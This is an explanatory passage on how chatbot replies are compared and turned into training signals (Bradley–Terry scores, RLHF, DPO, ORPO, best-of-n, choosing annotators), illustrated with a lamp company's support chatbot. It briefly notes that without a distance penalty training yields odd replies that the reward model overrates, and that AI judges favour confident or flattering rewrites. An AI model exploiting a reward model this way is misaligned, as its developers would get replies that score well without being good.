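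A plain comparison also doesn't show how much better the winner is. Suppose the lamp company tests two versions of its chatbot on three messages. On the first, version 1 correctly asks for a photo, while version 2 promises a refund without one. On the other two, version 2 has a slightly friendlier sign-off. Version 2 wins two comparisons to one, though a manager would choose version 1.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that this problem is general, and that no training method that relies only on choices between replies to the same message can always find the model its developer would like best, however many comparisons it has. The choices don't contain the information needed to weigh an improvement on one message against a loss on another. Asking more people doesn't necessarily help. Nearly everyone will prefer a reply without a typo to the same reply with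 one, and nearly everyone who knows the photo rule will prefer A to B, so the two preferences look equally strong.

To address this, Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgements, and said that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices, though part of that gap may exist only because the first model had learned the scale of the amounts. The researchers also report better results on standard chatbot tests. However, nobody paid anything, and the researchers had to adjust for some annotators naming larger sums than others. So each annotator's private scale matters again, although it now applies to the difference between two answers and can't reverse the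 annotator's choice.

Many companies already ask raters how strongly they prefer one reply to the other. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's online textbook, describes five-point scales that run from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", and eight-point scales that don't allow ties. But developers often reduce these answers to a plain win or loss before training the reward model.

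Some pairs have no clear winner. If one reply is warm but false and the other is honest but cold, an annotator who has to choose will record a preference that doesn't show how reluctant it was. Allowing ties helps, but as Kreutzer and colleagues point out, a tie doesn't show whether both replies are good or both are bad. Choices can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A, so that no set of scores fits them all. Christiano thought this was tolerable. If training treats the choices as a contest between replies, it should settle, if it settles at all, on replies that no alternative reliably beats.

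### Style and substance side by side

Putting two replies side by side draws attention to how they differ, and the most visible difference may not be the most important. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that this can badly mislead AI judges. They didn't test people, and their four judges were Llama and Qwen models from 2024, well behind today's best models.

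The researchers took pairs of chatbot answers and recorded which one each AI judge preferred. They then had another language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, while keeping its content the same, and asked the judges again. When the judges compared the two answers directly, they switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases. When they scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, they switched in only 9%.

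A judge that gives nearly everything the same score would also be hard to mislead, so stability alone doesn't show that the scores were good. But Tripathi and colleagues ran a second experiment with instructions about formatting, such as the number of paragraphs, so a program could check whether each answer followed them. When both answers followed every instruction, the judges gave them equal scores 85–93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons. When one answer broke an instruction and sounded more confident, direct comparisons became much less accurate, while scoring remained about as accurate as before.

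People do not necessarily react in the same way. Song and colleagues' translators marked a larger number of serious accuracy errors in Chinese-to-English translations when they saw two at once. They had previously classed some of these as errors of style or terminology, but a check of 50 passages found many accuracy errors that they had missed entirely the first time. The number did not increase for English-to-German translations.

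Comparing two support replies may or may not help an annotator catch a mistake. An annotator who reads only B may never think of the photo rule. Next to A, which asks for a photo, B's "there's nothing more you need to do" is an obvious contradiction, and a careful annotator would look up the policy. A hurried one might just pick the friendlier reply. If both replies promised a refund without a photo, comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

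### When to use scores instead

Scores are better when the company needs to know whether a reply is good enough to send. As Lambert notes, the preferred answer in a comparison is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong. A chatbot could win every comparison against last month's version and still make promises that the company can't keep. To catch those promises, someone has to judge its replies one at a time, with a score or an accept-or-reject label. Scores can also show whether the chatbot handles refunds worse than wifi problems, which comparisons between replies to the same message can't.

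The case for scores is strongest when they have a fixed meaning. A strict annotator and a lenient one mean the same thing by "two false statements about the refund policy", but not by "6 out of 10 for warmth". The history of machine translation supports this. Song and colleagues recount how the field's main annual competition switched from five-point scores to rankings in 2007, because judges agreed more on rankings, and then to scores out of 100 in 2016. As the systems improved, excellent human translations began to score below machine ones. In 2021 the organisers turned to experts who mark specific errors, and a formula calculates the score from those errors.

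For the lamp company, this suggests scoring accuracy against the written policy and using comparisons for tone and length, where nobody can say what a score of 6 means. Scoring accuracy separately would also protect it from an AI judge's bias towards confident-sounding replies. If the staff can't tell which format suits a quality, they can follow the advice of Shah and colleagues and try both on a small sample where they already know the right answers. Each comparison gives less information than a score, so comparisons are worth using if their error rate is lower by enough to make up for it.

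## How do comparisons become a training signal?

Suppose the lamp company's staff have compared a few thousand pairs of replies. RLHF first fits scores to these choices, then trains the policy model to write replies that score well. Newer methods skip one of these steps, but most start from the same formula for how people choose.

### From choices to scores

That formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. A version of it also ranks chess players. It gives each reply a score, *r*, and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

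P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))),

where exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Suppose reply A, the brief apology that asks for a photo, scores 1.2. Reply B, the effusive one that promises a refund without a photo, scores 0.2. The difference is 1, so an annotator picks A with a probability of 0.731, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 2 would give 0.881.

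*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from an assumption much like Thurstone's, except that the random part of each impression follows a slightly lopsided curve, called the Gumbel distribution, instead of the bell curve, and is independent for each reply.

To find scores that fit the staff's choices, the training software uses a loss, a number that is higher when the fit is worse. For each comparison, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the annotator's choice. The loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313 if the annotator chose A and −log 0.269 = 1.313 if the annotator chose B. The software adjusts the scores to lower the average loss over all the comparisons, and choices that the formula gave a low probability move the scores more. A choice of A moves the two scores apart in proportion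 to 0.269, while a choice of B moves them together in proportion to 0.731.

If 100 annotators compared A and B and 73 chose A, the best-fitting difference between their scores would be about 1. If all 100 chose A, the loss would keep falling as the scores moved further apart, so developers have to stop the training or limit the size of the scores. The gap between two scores therefore reflects how reliably people choose one reply over the other, not how much the choice matters, which is the problem Whitfill and Slocum identified.

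The scores also predict comparisons that nobody made. Suppose the curt reply C scores −0.3. Then B should beat C 62% of the time, and A should beat C 82% of the time, even if no annotator ever saw A and C together. (Staff who know the photo rule might well put C above B. These scores could come from annotators who didn't all know it.)

### Scores without a zero

Adding 5 to every score gives A 6.2 and B 5.2. The difference is still 1, so the probability is still 0.731 and the loss doesn't change. Both sets of scores therefore fit the comparisons equally well. As Zeng and colleagues note, the comparisons determine a unique set of scores only if someone fixes the score of one reply in advance.

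The arbitrary amount can also differ between customer messages, because annotators only compare replies to the same message. If the best reply about the lamp scores 1.2 and the best reply about the wifi scores 3.0, that doesn't mean the chatbot is better at wifi problems. A score of 1.2 also doesn't show that A meets the company's quality bar, the minimum standard for sending a reply.

The company could give the scores a zero point by including one stock reply in the comparisons for every message, perhaps "I'm passing you to a colleague who can help", and fixing its score at 0. A positive score would then mean that annotators usually prefer the chatbot's reply to a handover. This seems a sensible quality bar for a support chatbot, although the extra comparisons would take staff time.

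### From compared replies to new ones

RLHF uses a reward model that can score any reply, because the policy model keeps writing replies that no annotator has seen. A table of scores for A, B and C would not cover these new replies. The reward model is usually a language model that developers have altered to read a customer message and a reply and produce a single number instead of the next word.

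The software can change *r*(A) only by adjusting the reward model's internal numbers, which also changes the scores of similar replies. If replies asking for a photo have won most of their comparisons, a new reply such as "Sorry about the cracked mug. Send us a photo and we'll refund you" will probably get a high score, even though nobody has compared it with anything. The reward model doesn't need separate comparisons for every product because its earlier training on large amounts of text has already linked mugs with lamps and "cracked" with "in pieces".

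A reward model lets a few thousand judgements guide far more training. Suppose the policy model practises on 20,000 old customer messages and writes eight replies to each. An annotator who spent 30 seconds on each of those 160,000 replies would need more than 1,300 hours. The reward model can score them all after learning from perhaps 5,000 comparisons. Similarly, 900 comparisons were enough to guide 70 hours of simulated backflips.

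The reward model may have learned the wrong pattern, so developers usually hold back some comparisons and count how often it gives the annotator's choice the higher score. The lamp company should hold back all comparisons about some products, as well as comparisons for individual messages. Otherwise, a reward model that had only learned what staff like to see in replies about lamps could pass the test.

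The reward model also needs the relevant facts. If its input contains only the message and the reply, it may learn to reward asking for a photo, and keep doing so after the company has stopped requiring one. Including the current refund policy in the input gives it a chance to learn that the reply should match the policy.

### Raising the score while staying close

The second step of RLHF trains the policy model to raise its average score. It starts as a copy of a reference model, which stays unchanged throughout. The reference model is typically a chatbot that has already had supervised fine-tuning, meaning training to imitate good example replies. The quantity to maximise is

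average score − *β* × (distance from the reference model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over the replies that the policy model now writes. It is zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy model gives more probability to replies that the reference model would rarely write. The number *β* sets how strongly training penalises this distance. Without the penalty, training tends to produce odd replies that the reward model scores too highly.

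Suppose A, B and C are the only possible replies to the lamp message, and the reference model writes them with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. The best new probabilities have an exact formula:

new probability = reference probability × exp(*r*/*β*) / *Z*,

where *Z* is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to 1. With *β* = 0.5, this gives:

| Reply | Reference probability | Score | Reference probability × exp(*r*/*β*) | New probability |
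|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.20 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Always writing A would raise the average score to 1.2, but the distance would be 1.61, leaving 0.40 after the penalty. The mixture in the table has an average score of 0.88, but its distance is 0.63, which leaves 0.57. Changing nothing would give 0.25.

A smaller *β* reduces the penalty for distance. At *β* = 0.25, A's probability rises to 0.95, and at 0.1 the chatbot would almost always write A. At *β* = 2, B would still be the most likely reply, at 0.47. Adding 5 to every score doesn't change these probabilities, because it multiplies every row by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by *Z*.

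Real chatbots have far more than three possible replies. Zeng and colleagues mention that the language model Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which allows about 10¹⁵³ different replies of 30 tokens. Nobody can calculate *Z* over that many replies, so training has to approach the solution by trial and error.

One way to do this is REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). The policy model writes several replies to the same message, and the software compares each reply's score with the average score of the others. If the model wrote A, B and C once each, A's score would be 1.25 above the average of the other two, B's would be 0.25 below, and C's would be 1.00 below. Leaving the distance penalty aside, the software then makes A more likely, B slightly less likely and C much less likely.

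OpenAI used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for the models that led to ChatGPT. PPO limits the size of each update and trains another model, called a critic, to estimate how well a half-written reply will score. The critic takes up memory, and Zeng and colleagues cite work arguing that training language models doesn't require so much caution.

### Removing the reward model

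Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the exact solution above in reverse. If scores determine the best probabilities, then the probabilities must also reveal the scores. Write *p* for the policy model's probability and ref for the reference model's. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

*r*(A) = *β* log(*p*(A)/ref(A)) + *β* log *Z*.

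The last term is the same for every reply to the same message, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another:

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = *β* log(*p*(A)/ref(A)) − *β* log(*p*(B)/ref(B)).

The numbers in the table confirm this. Half of log(0.71/0.2) is 0.63, half of log(0.24/0.5) is −0.37, and the difference is 1.00, as it should be. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only this difference, so it becomes

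P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*β* log(*p*(A)/ref(A)) − *β* log(*p*(B)/ref(B))])).

Every quantity on the right is either *β* or a probability that one of the two language models can calculate. Training minimises the same loss as before, but adjusts the policy model itself. The policy and reference models start out identical, so the formula initially gives 0.5 for every pair and the loss is 0.693. If an annotator chose A, training raises A's probability relative to B's. Training uses only the probabilities of replies that annotators have already compared, so the policy model doesn't have to write any new ones.

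The derivation assumes that the policy model's probabilities are the exact solution for some set of scores, but DPO's training does not enforce this. The loss depends on the ratio of *p*(A) to *p*(B), not on the size of either. If both halved, to 0.355 and 0.12, and C rose to 0.525, the loss on this comparison would be the same, but the chatbot would write C, the curt reply, more than half the time.

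Zeng and colleagues give an extreme example from earlier work. The reference model writes two replies equally often and never writes a third, and the only data is one comparison between the first two. DPO's loss is at its lowest whenever the losing reply has zero probability, even if the third reply gets nearly all the probability. RLHF's exact solution can't give the third reply any probability, because it multiplies each reply's probability under the reference model, which is zero for the third. Zeng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't use DPO when the comparisons cover the possible replies poorly.

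It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In one test on a general dataset of conversations with AI assistants, GPT-4 preferred the model trained with PPO 42% of the time and the one trained with DPO 30% of the time, with the rest tied. Microsoft, which sells DPO training, describes it as faster and computationally lighter than RLHF "while being equally effective at alignment". The test is better evidence than the sales claim, but it relied on an AI judge and did not cover customer support.

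A fairly simple remedy is for the company to train with DPO, collect replies from the new version, have staff compare them, and train again. Each round covers the replies the chatbot has recently started to write.

### ORPO and best-of-n

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which appeared in 2024, also needs no reference model. One part of its loss trains the policy model to imitate the preferred reply, as in supervised fine-tuning. The other part penalises the model for assigning a higher probability to the rejected reply than to the preferred one.

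The penalty uses the average probability per token (a geometric mean), so that a long reply doesn't look unlikely just because it is long. It divides this average by one minus itself to get the odds. Suppose the average is 0.6 for A and 0.75 for B, perhaps because gushing apologies are so common that each word is easy to predict. The odds are then 1.5 for A and 3 for B, a ratio of one half. Putting the logarithm of this ratio through the Bradley–Terry curve gives a probability of one third, and a loss of 1.10. The software multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds the result to the imitation loss.

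ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single run, with only one model in memory. But it trains the chatbot to copy every preferred reply, even if both replies in the pair promised a refund without a photo. It also has nothing to keep the new chatbot close to the old one, apart from how gently the company trains it.

Best-of-*n* selection does not change the policy model. The chatbot writes *n* replies to each customer message, the reward model scores them, and the customer sees only the highest-scoring one. Stiennon and colleagues used the same procedure to show the effect of choosing summaries by ROUGE score. With the reference probabilities above, the chance that at least one of four replies is A is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, and with eight replies it is 83%.

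Selection can make a reply at most *n* times as likely as before, which limits how far it can move from the reference model. This makes it safer than training in one respect, but also weaker. If the chatbot wrote replies like A only once in a thousand attempts, choosing from 16 would produce such a reply less than 2% of the time.

### What one company can use

The methods put different demands on a company with a single support chatbot:

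| Method | Models needed during training of the policy model | Extra work for each customer message | Can add coded rules to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with PPO | Policy, reference, reward and critic | None | Yes |
| RLHF with RLOO | Policy, reference and reward | None | Yes |
| DPO | Policy and reference | None | No |
| ORPO | Policy | None | No |
| Best-of-*n* | None | *n* replies to write and score | Yes |

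All five need comparisons, and RLHF also needs customer messages to practise on, which a support team already has. DPO can need less memory than the table suggests, because the software can calculate the reference model's probabilities beforehand and then remove that model from memory. Best-of-*n* needs computing power to train the reward model, and then extra computing power for every message the chatbot answers. At eight replies per message, a chatbot that handles 50,000 messages a month would have to write 400,000 replies.

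RLHF and best-of-*n* give the company more control than DPO or ORPO because they use an explicit score. A programmer can override the score with coded checks, such as the rule against refunds with no photo on file. The company can also read the replies the reward model scores highest and look for mistakes before they affect training. With DPO or ORPO, the only way to enforce the refund rule is to include enough comparisons in which the reply that breaks it loses.

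For a time, DPO was the easiest method to buy. *Direct preference optimization*, OpenAI's guide to its service, lists "Generating chat messages with the right tone and style" among the recommended uses. Customers upload a file in which each entry contains a message, a preferred reply and a rejected one. Only the chatbot's last reply may differ, so the service can't learn from comparisons of whole conversations. Customers can set *β* anywhere from 0 to 2, or let the service choose. OpenAI advises them to run supervised fine-tuning on some of the preferred replies first, so that DPO starts from a model that already writes roughly the right kind of reply.

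However, OpenAI is closing this service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never used fine-tuning lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. Remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will stop working when OpenAI retires the models they are built on, which for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini is 14 January 2027, eight days after the deadline for new jobs. A company that doesn't already have a fine-tuned chatbot there can't start now, and the service would be of little use to it even if it could.

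Microsoft continued to offer DPO after OpenAI began to withdraw it. In February, Microsoft (2026) published a guide to running DPO on Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and in May the company's overview of fine-tuning still listed DPO as one of three training methods. Microsoft gave new customers until 31 March 2026 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and plans to retire the current version of GPT-4o a year later. When Microsoft (2024) added DPO to the platform, it charged the same for it as for supervised fine-tuning and gave 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range for *β*.

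The alternative is to train an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anyone can download. This requires someone who can run the training, but no provider can then withdraw the method or retire the model. In either case, the comparisons are worth keeping, because the same file of messages, preferred replies and rejected replies will work with DPO, ORPO or a new reward model. Comparisons of an old chatbot's replies do become less useful as the new chatbot's replies grow less like them.

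For a first attempt with a few thousand comparisons, DPO is probably the best choice if the company can fine-tune its model, because it has the fewest parts that can go wrong. If the company can only rent a model that it can't change, best-of-*n* still works. RLHF makes more sense once the company wants to combine learned scores with coded rules, or has run several rounds of DPO and stopped seeing improvement. These recommendations are not based on a direct comparison of the methods in customer support.

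### What the mathematics assumes about people

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each reply has a single score and that people's choices depart from these scores only at random. An annotator who has never heard of the photo rule will make the same mistake repeatedly, choosing B over A, and the formula counts each choice as evidence that B is better. More comparisons from the same annotator would only make the wrong score more certain.

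Giving each answer a single score can't capture circular choices, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Zeng and colleagues show that three people's combined choices can be circular even if each person's ranking is consistent. They describe a method that learns the probability of each choice directly, without scores, and then looks for a chatbot that no rival would beat more than half the time. In one summarising test, a model trained this way won 59.8% of comparisons against a model trained by RLHF.

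The formula also relies on people making some mistakes. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is worth taking, but it wouldn't be if the prize were 9. Someone who always prefers the better outcome will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing in both cases, so their choices between these outcomes can't show whether the prize is 11 or 9. Choices reveal the size of a difference only if people sometimes choose the worse outcome, and do so more often when the two outcomes are close in value.

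Most work on RLHF, including the 2017 backflip experiment, assumes that people comparing two clips of behaviour prefer the one with the larger total reward. Knox and colleagues suggested that people instead judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour, which they call regret. Suppose one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because the car has not crashed yet, but most people would prefer the second.

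To test this, researchers taught people a simple game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Each move cost a dollar or two, reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, and hitting a sheep lost 50. The participants then compared pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 choices from 50 people. Random guessing would predict these choices with an average loss of 0.69. The total-reward model had a loss of 0.62 and the regret model 0.57, which means they gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 54% and 57%. Regret fits better, but both models leave most of what people chose unexplained.

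With roughly 180 choices or more, both models always led to near-perfect driving, but with fewer than 100, the regret model did so more often than the other.

A support conversation usually has several turns, so an annotator who prefers A to B may be thinking partly of what happens next, when the customer sends a photo and gets a refund without an argument. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that the learned score then measures how much worse a reply is than the best one available at that point, rather than the reward for that turn alone. On this reading, A, B and C would score 0, −1 and −1.5, which fits the comparisons exactly as well as the original scores.

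Standard RLHF trains a chatbot to find the highest-scoring reply at each turn, without adding up scores over the conversation. This would be short-sighted if the scores were ordinary rewards, because a reply that scores well now could cause trouble later. It is the right thing to do if the scores already take the future into account, and the software would be the same. Knox and colleagues think this may explain why RLHF works well despite its doubtful assumption about people.

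Adding up the scores is riskier, because comparisons don't determine where zero is on the scale. Suppose a single reply that solves the problem scores 1.2, while a rambling exchange has three replies that score 0.5 each, so the exchange wins by 1.5 to 1.2. Subtracting 1 from every score changes none of the predicted choices, but the single reply now wins by 0.2 to −1.5. Depending on an arbitrary constant, training could teach the chatbot to drag conversations out or cut them short. Knox and colleagues found the same effect in small simulated grid games, where some of the learned scores made it best to go round in circles forever and others to end the game as soon as possible.

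Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's choices fit the formula instead. Training participants to judge by total reward or by regret brought their choices close to the measure they had been taught. But on a new task, the training for one of the two measures had no effect, possibly because applying it was too tiring. Rewording the question alone helped in some settings and not others. They also note that the competing models of preference mostly agree when people compare single replies, so the lamp company can largely ignore the dispute until it starts comparing whole conversations.

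## Who should judge the replies, and what should they be asked?

RLHF, DPO and related methods reproduce the preferences of whoever made the comparisons. If the annotators don't know the photo rule, the chatbot may learn to write replies like B, the effusive one that promises a refund without a photo.

### Support agents, hired raters and customers

The company's own support agents know the photo rule and have dealt with the arguments that follow a broken promise, but they also have customers to answer. Hired raters are easier to find in large numbers, but they know only what the company tells them. Customers know whether a reply helped them, but few know the refund policy, and many would be happy to get B.

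*Style Over Substance* (2023) shows that non-experts can miss major factual errors. It compares how expert and crowd annotators judge chatbot answers that vary in length and number of errors, and turns their choices into Elo ratings, the chess version of Bradley–Terry scores. When crowd workers judged accuracy, short answers with several major factual errors were rated 955 and correct short answers 963. At those ratings, the correct answer would win about 51% of the time. Experts were good at finding the errors, though they missed some. But when they judged helpfulness, they favoured long answers more strongly than the crowd did, which matters to a company that wants concise replies.

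Judging warmth depends less on knowing the rules, but experts and crowd workers can disagree about emotion too. In *PO-EMO* (2020), both groups labelled the emotions in short passages of poetry. Agreement among the experts was 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement between the experts and ten crowd workers averaged 0.24, although it rose steadily as the researchers added workers. Poems are harder to interpret than apologies, so the gap may be smaller for support replies.

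Raters can also agree with each other and still be wrong. *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search* (2023) describes a small study in which crowd workers marked the text relevant to a question. They agreed much more when marking sentences than when marking paragraphs, but the researchers concluded that marking paragraphs gave better data overall, judged against experts' labels. The lamp company should therefore check hired raters against its own support agents, not only against each other.

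The lamp company could test raters before they start. For *HREF* (2024), raters had to judge at least nine out of ten easy pairs correctly to qualify. The company's test could include pairs in which the warmer reply breaks policy, with the policy shown beside them on screen.

Hired raters may also cost more than the company expects. Lambert's example of a smaller contract with a data supplier is about $500,000 for data delivered over six weeks. Lambert also warns that buyers often have to throw away much of the early data. By comparison, a support agent who spent a minute on each of 5,000 comparisons would need 83 hours, or about two working weeks. It makes sense for a company with one chatbot to start with its own agents.

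### One overall verdict or one for each quality

An annotator who only says which reply is better doesn't show how they weighed accuracy, concision and warmth. Suppose a support agent prefers a brief apology to a curt reply. If the agent also says that the apology is warmer but less concise, and that both are accurate, a program can infer that the agent thought the extra warmth was worth the extra words.

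*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* describes a way to learn how much each feature matters by asking people which of two things they prefer overall and which they prefer on each feature. The software fits scores to all the answers together. People also say which features decided their choice. In the main test, on choosing mushrooms, someone might mention only colour and shape. The software then assumes that weight made no difference, swaps the two mushrooms' weights, and adds the resulting pair as a new comparison with the same winner.

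In simulations, this method needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate scores than using overall verdicts alone, especially when only one of the six features mattered. A user study found that the extra questions didn't significantly increase people's effort. But mushrooms suit the method unusually well, because each one has a short list of features whose values add up. Support replies suit it less well, because nobody can swap the warmth of two replies without changing something else about them.

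The company could also set the weights itself. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses AI judges to label each quality separately, then turns the labels into preferences with a fixed hierarchy. The lamp company might compare replies on accuracy first, then on warmth if they tie, then on concision if they tie again. A would beat B on accuracy and C on warmth, and nobody would have to decide how many extra words a kind phrase justifies. But a strict order also gives odd results, because a very slightly warmer reply would beat an equally accurate one half its length.

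If nobody sets the weights, the amount of data for each quality may do so by accident. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, used DPO to train a chatbot that speaks aloud. They built separate sets of comparisons for the sense of the reply, the naturalness of the voice, its intelligibility, and how closely its emotion matched a human speaker's. Automatic evaluators supplied the judgements for all 165,700 comparisons. The researchers trained some versions on one set and others on several sets pooled together:

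| Measure | Before training | Trained on that quality alone | Trained on all except emotion | Trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense, scored by an AI judge (higher is better) | 6.18 | 6.33 | 6.29 | 6.33 |
| Naturalness of voice (higher is better) | 2.16 | 3.06 | 2.85 | 2.85 |
| Word errors when transcribed (lower is better) | 6.1% | 3.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Average rank for emotional match among five systems (lower is better) | 2.29 | 1.98 | Not given | 3.00 |

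Training on a single quality improved that quality. Arora and colleagues conclude that the improvement was selective, but their main results score each version only on the quality it was trained for, so they don't show whether the others changed. Training on all four sets of comparisons improved sense, naturalness and intelligibility, but made the emotional match worse than before training. The researchers suspect that the AI judge's preference for safe, generic replies caused this. Emotion also accounted for only 13% of the comparisons, and the researchers pooled the sets without balancing them. A support company that combined 4,000 comparisons about accuracy with 600 about warmth would likewise risk making its chatbot less warm.

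Separate verdicts on qualities such as accuracy and tone are most useful alongside an overall verdict, which shows how the annotators weigh those qualities. Separate verdicts also let the company have support agents judge accuracy and hired raters judge tone. If the company later decides that its chatbot is too chatty, it can change how much each quality counts without collecting new comparisons.

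### The wording of the question

The wording of the question matters even when people give only a single overall verdict. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had three groups of nine people compare routes in a simple driving game, with a different question for each group. The first group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The second was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and its choices fitted the total-reward model of preference significantly better. The third was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and its choices moved towards the regret model, but by too little to rule out chance. Both of the more specific questions led to reward functions that produced near-perfect driving more often.

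In a version of the game with random events, the researchers tried a question designed to fit a different model of preference, but it shifted people's choices significantly towards regret. The groups were tiny and the effects small, so the experiments don't identify a best wording, but they do show that rewording a question can have an unintended effect.

An agent comparing two support replies could reasonably say that the customer would rather receive B, but that they would send A. "Which would you send?" is closer to what the company wants to know than "Which is better?", because it prompts the agent to consider company policy. The company should also tell all annotators the same thing about how it will use their answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people changed their judgements when they believed they were training an AI system, sometimes to teach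 it norms that differed from their own first choice.

### One reply or the whole conversation

Suppose the chatbot sends five replies in a conversation about the lamp. It greets the customer, asks for a photo, wrongly says the photo shows no damage, apologises, and arranges the refund. An annotator might fairly rate the whole conversation as poor. But if training applies that rating to every reply, it makes the four reasonable replies less likely along with the bad one. Successful conversations containing similar replies should make those four likely again, but this takes many more conversations than judging each reply separately would.

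Judging replies one at a time misses problems that only show up over several messages. A customer who doesn't mind reading "I'll look into that for you" once will be infuriated by the third time. An unclear instruction may look harmless until the customer comes back two messages later having done the wrong thing.

In *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to work out how much each turn contributes to what follows. At various points in a conversation, their software tries different strategies for the next reply. One language model writes the reply, another plays the person seeking help, and a third scores each reply for empathy, information, naturalness and strategy. The software then simulates up to three further turns and gives the original strategy their average score. For example, a strategy followed by scores of 0.8, 0.7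 and 0.9 gets 0.8.

After training on these credits, the model picked the same strategy as the recorded supporter 65% of the time on a standard dataset, compared with 58% for GPT-4o. The gain is useful, but choosing the recorded strategy doesn't necessarily make someone feel better. The credits also came entirely from simulated conversations and AI scores, and the researchers chose to weight strategy twice as heavily as each of the other qualities.

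Lambert describes a simpler approach, in which annotators chat with the chatbot and choose between two replies at every turn. The conversation continues from the chosen reply. The annotator judges one turn at a time, but does so having seen the whole conversation up to that point. The lamp company could add a final question about the whole conversation and ask the annotator to mark where it went wrong.

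One drawback is that the annotator also plays the customer. Lambert credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with asking whether the person who writes a message should judge the reply, since people may favour replies that agree with them.

### When annotators disagree

Some disagreement between judges arises because individual judges are inconsistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one reply much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. If these inconsistencies are random, they tend to cancel out over many comparisons.

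Lasting differences between people don't cancel out. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the lamp replies A, B, C. The other 40% find A's line about "a quick snap" flippant and rank them B, C, A. If the company has every pair judged equally often, the results are:

| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
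| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

The Bradley–Terry model gives B the highest score, even though A beats each rival by 60% to 40% and most voters would therefore expect A to win. B's unanimous wins over C outweigh its losses to A. With C fixed at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. These scores predict that B will beat A 58% of the time, although only 40% of annotators chose B over A.

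The result also depends on which pairs the company collects. A would come out ahead without C, or if annotators compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens in general. With enough data and randomly chosen pairs, the Bradley–Terry model ranks replies by their average win rate. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. They trace the problem to hidden context, which is anything that affects people's judgements but isn't part of the reward model's input. In the lamp example, the hidden context is which of the two groups an annotator belongs to. It could also be whether the annotator knows the photo rule, or which question the company asked.

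In one example, a company's chatbot helps students apply to college and learns from its customers' preferences. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to leave out the grant, even though it matters a great deal to the other customers.

The voting rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If just over a third of the people who rank the lamp replies in the order A, B, C pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall below 0.6 and A would win. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but staff who care about the chatbot's tone might.

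Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range suggests people would disagree about the reply, and training can favour replies with a narrower range. They tested the model on data that mixed comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about avoiding harm. The model detected the conflict between the two aims, and scoring replies cautiously made it much less likely to prefer harmful answers that users had tricked a chatbot into giving.

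Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach*, studied disagreement in emotional support, which is closer to the lamp company's problem. They used about 17,000 replies, each labelled by two to four experts, and reduced the labels to acceptable or unacceptable. With so few labels per reply, one unusual expert can have a large effect, so they combined the experts' votes on each reply with what the model had learned from all the other replies.

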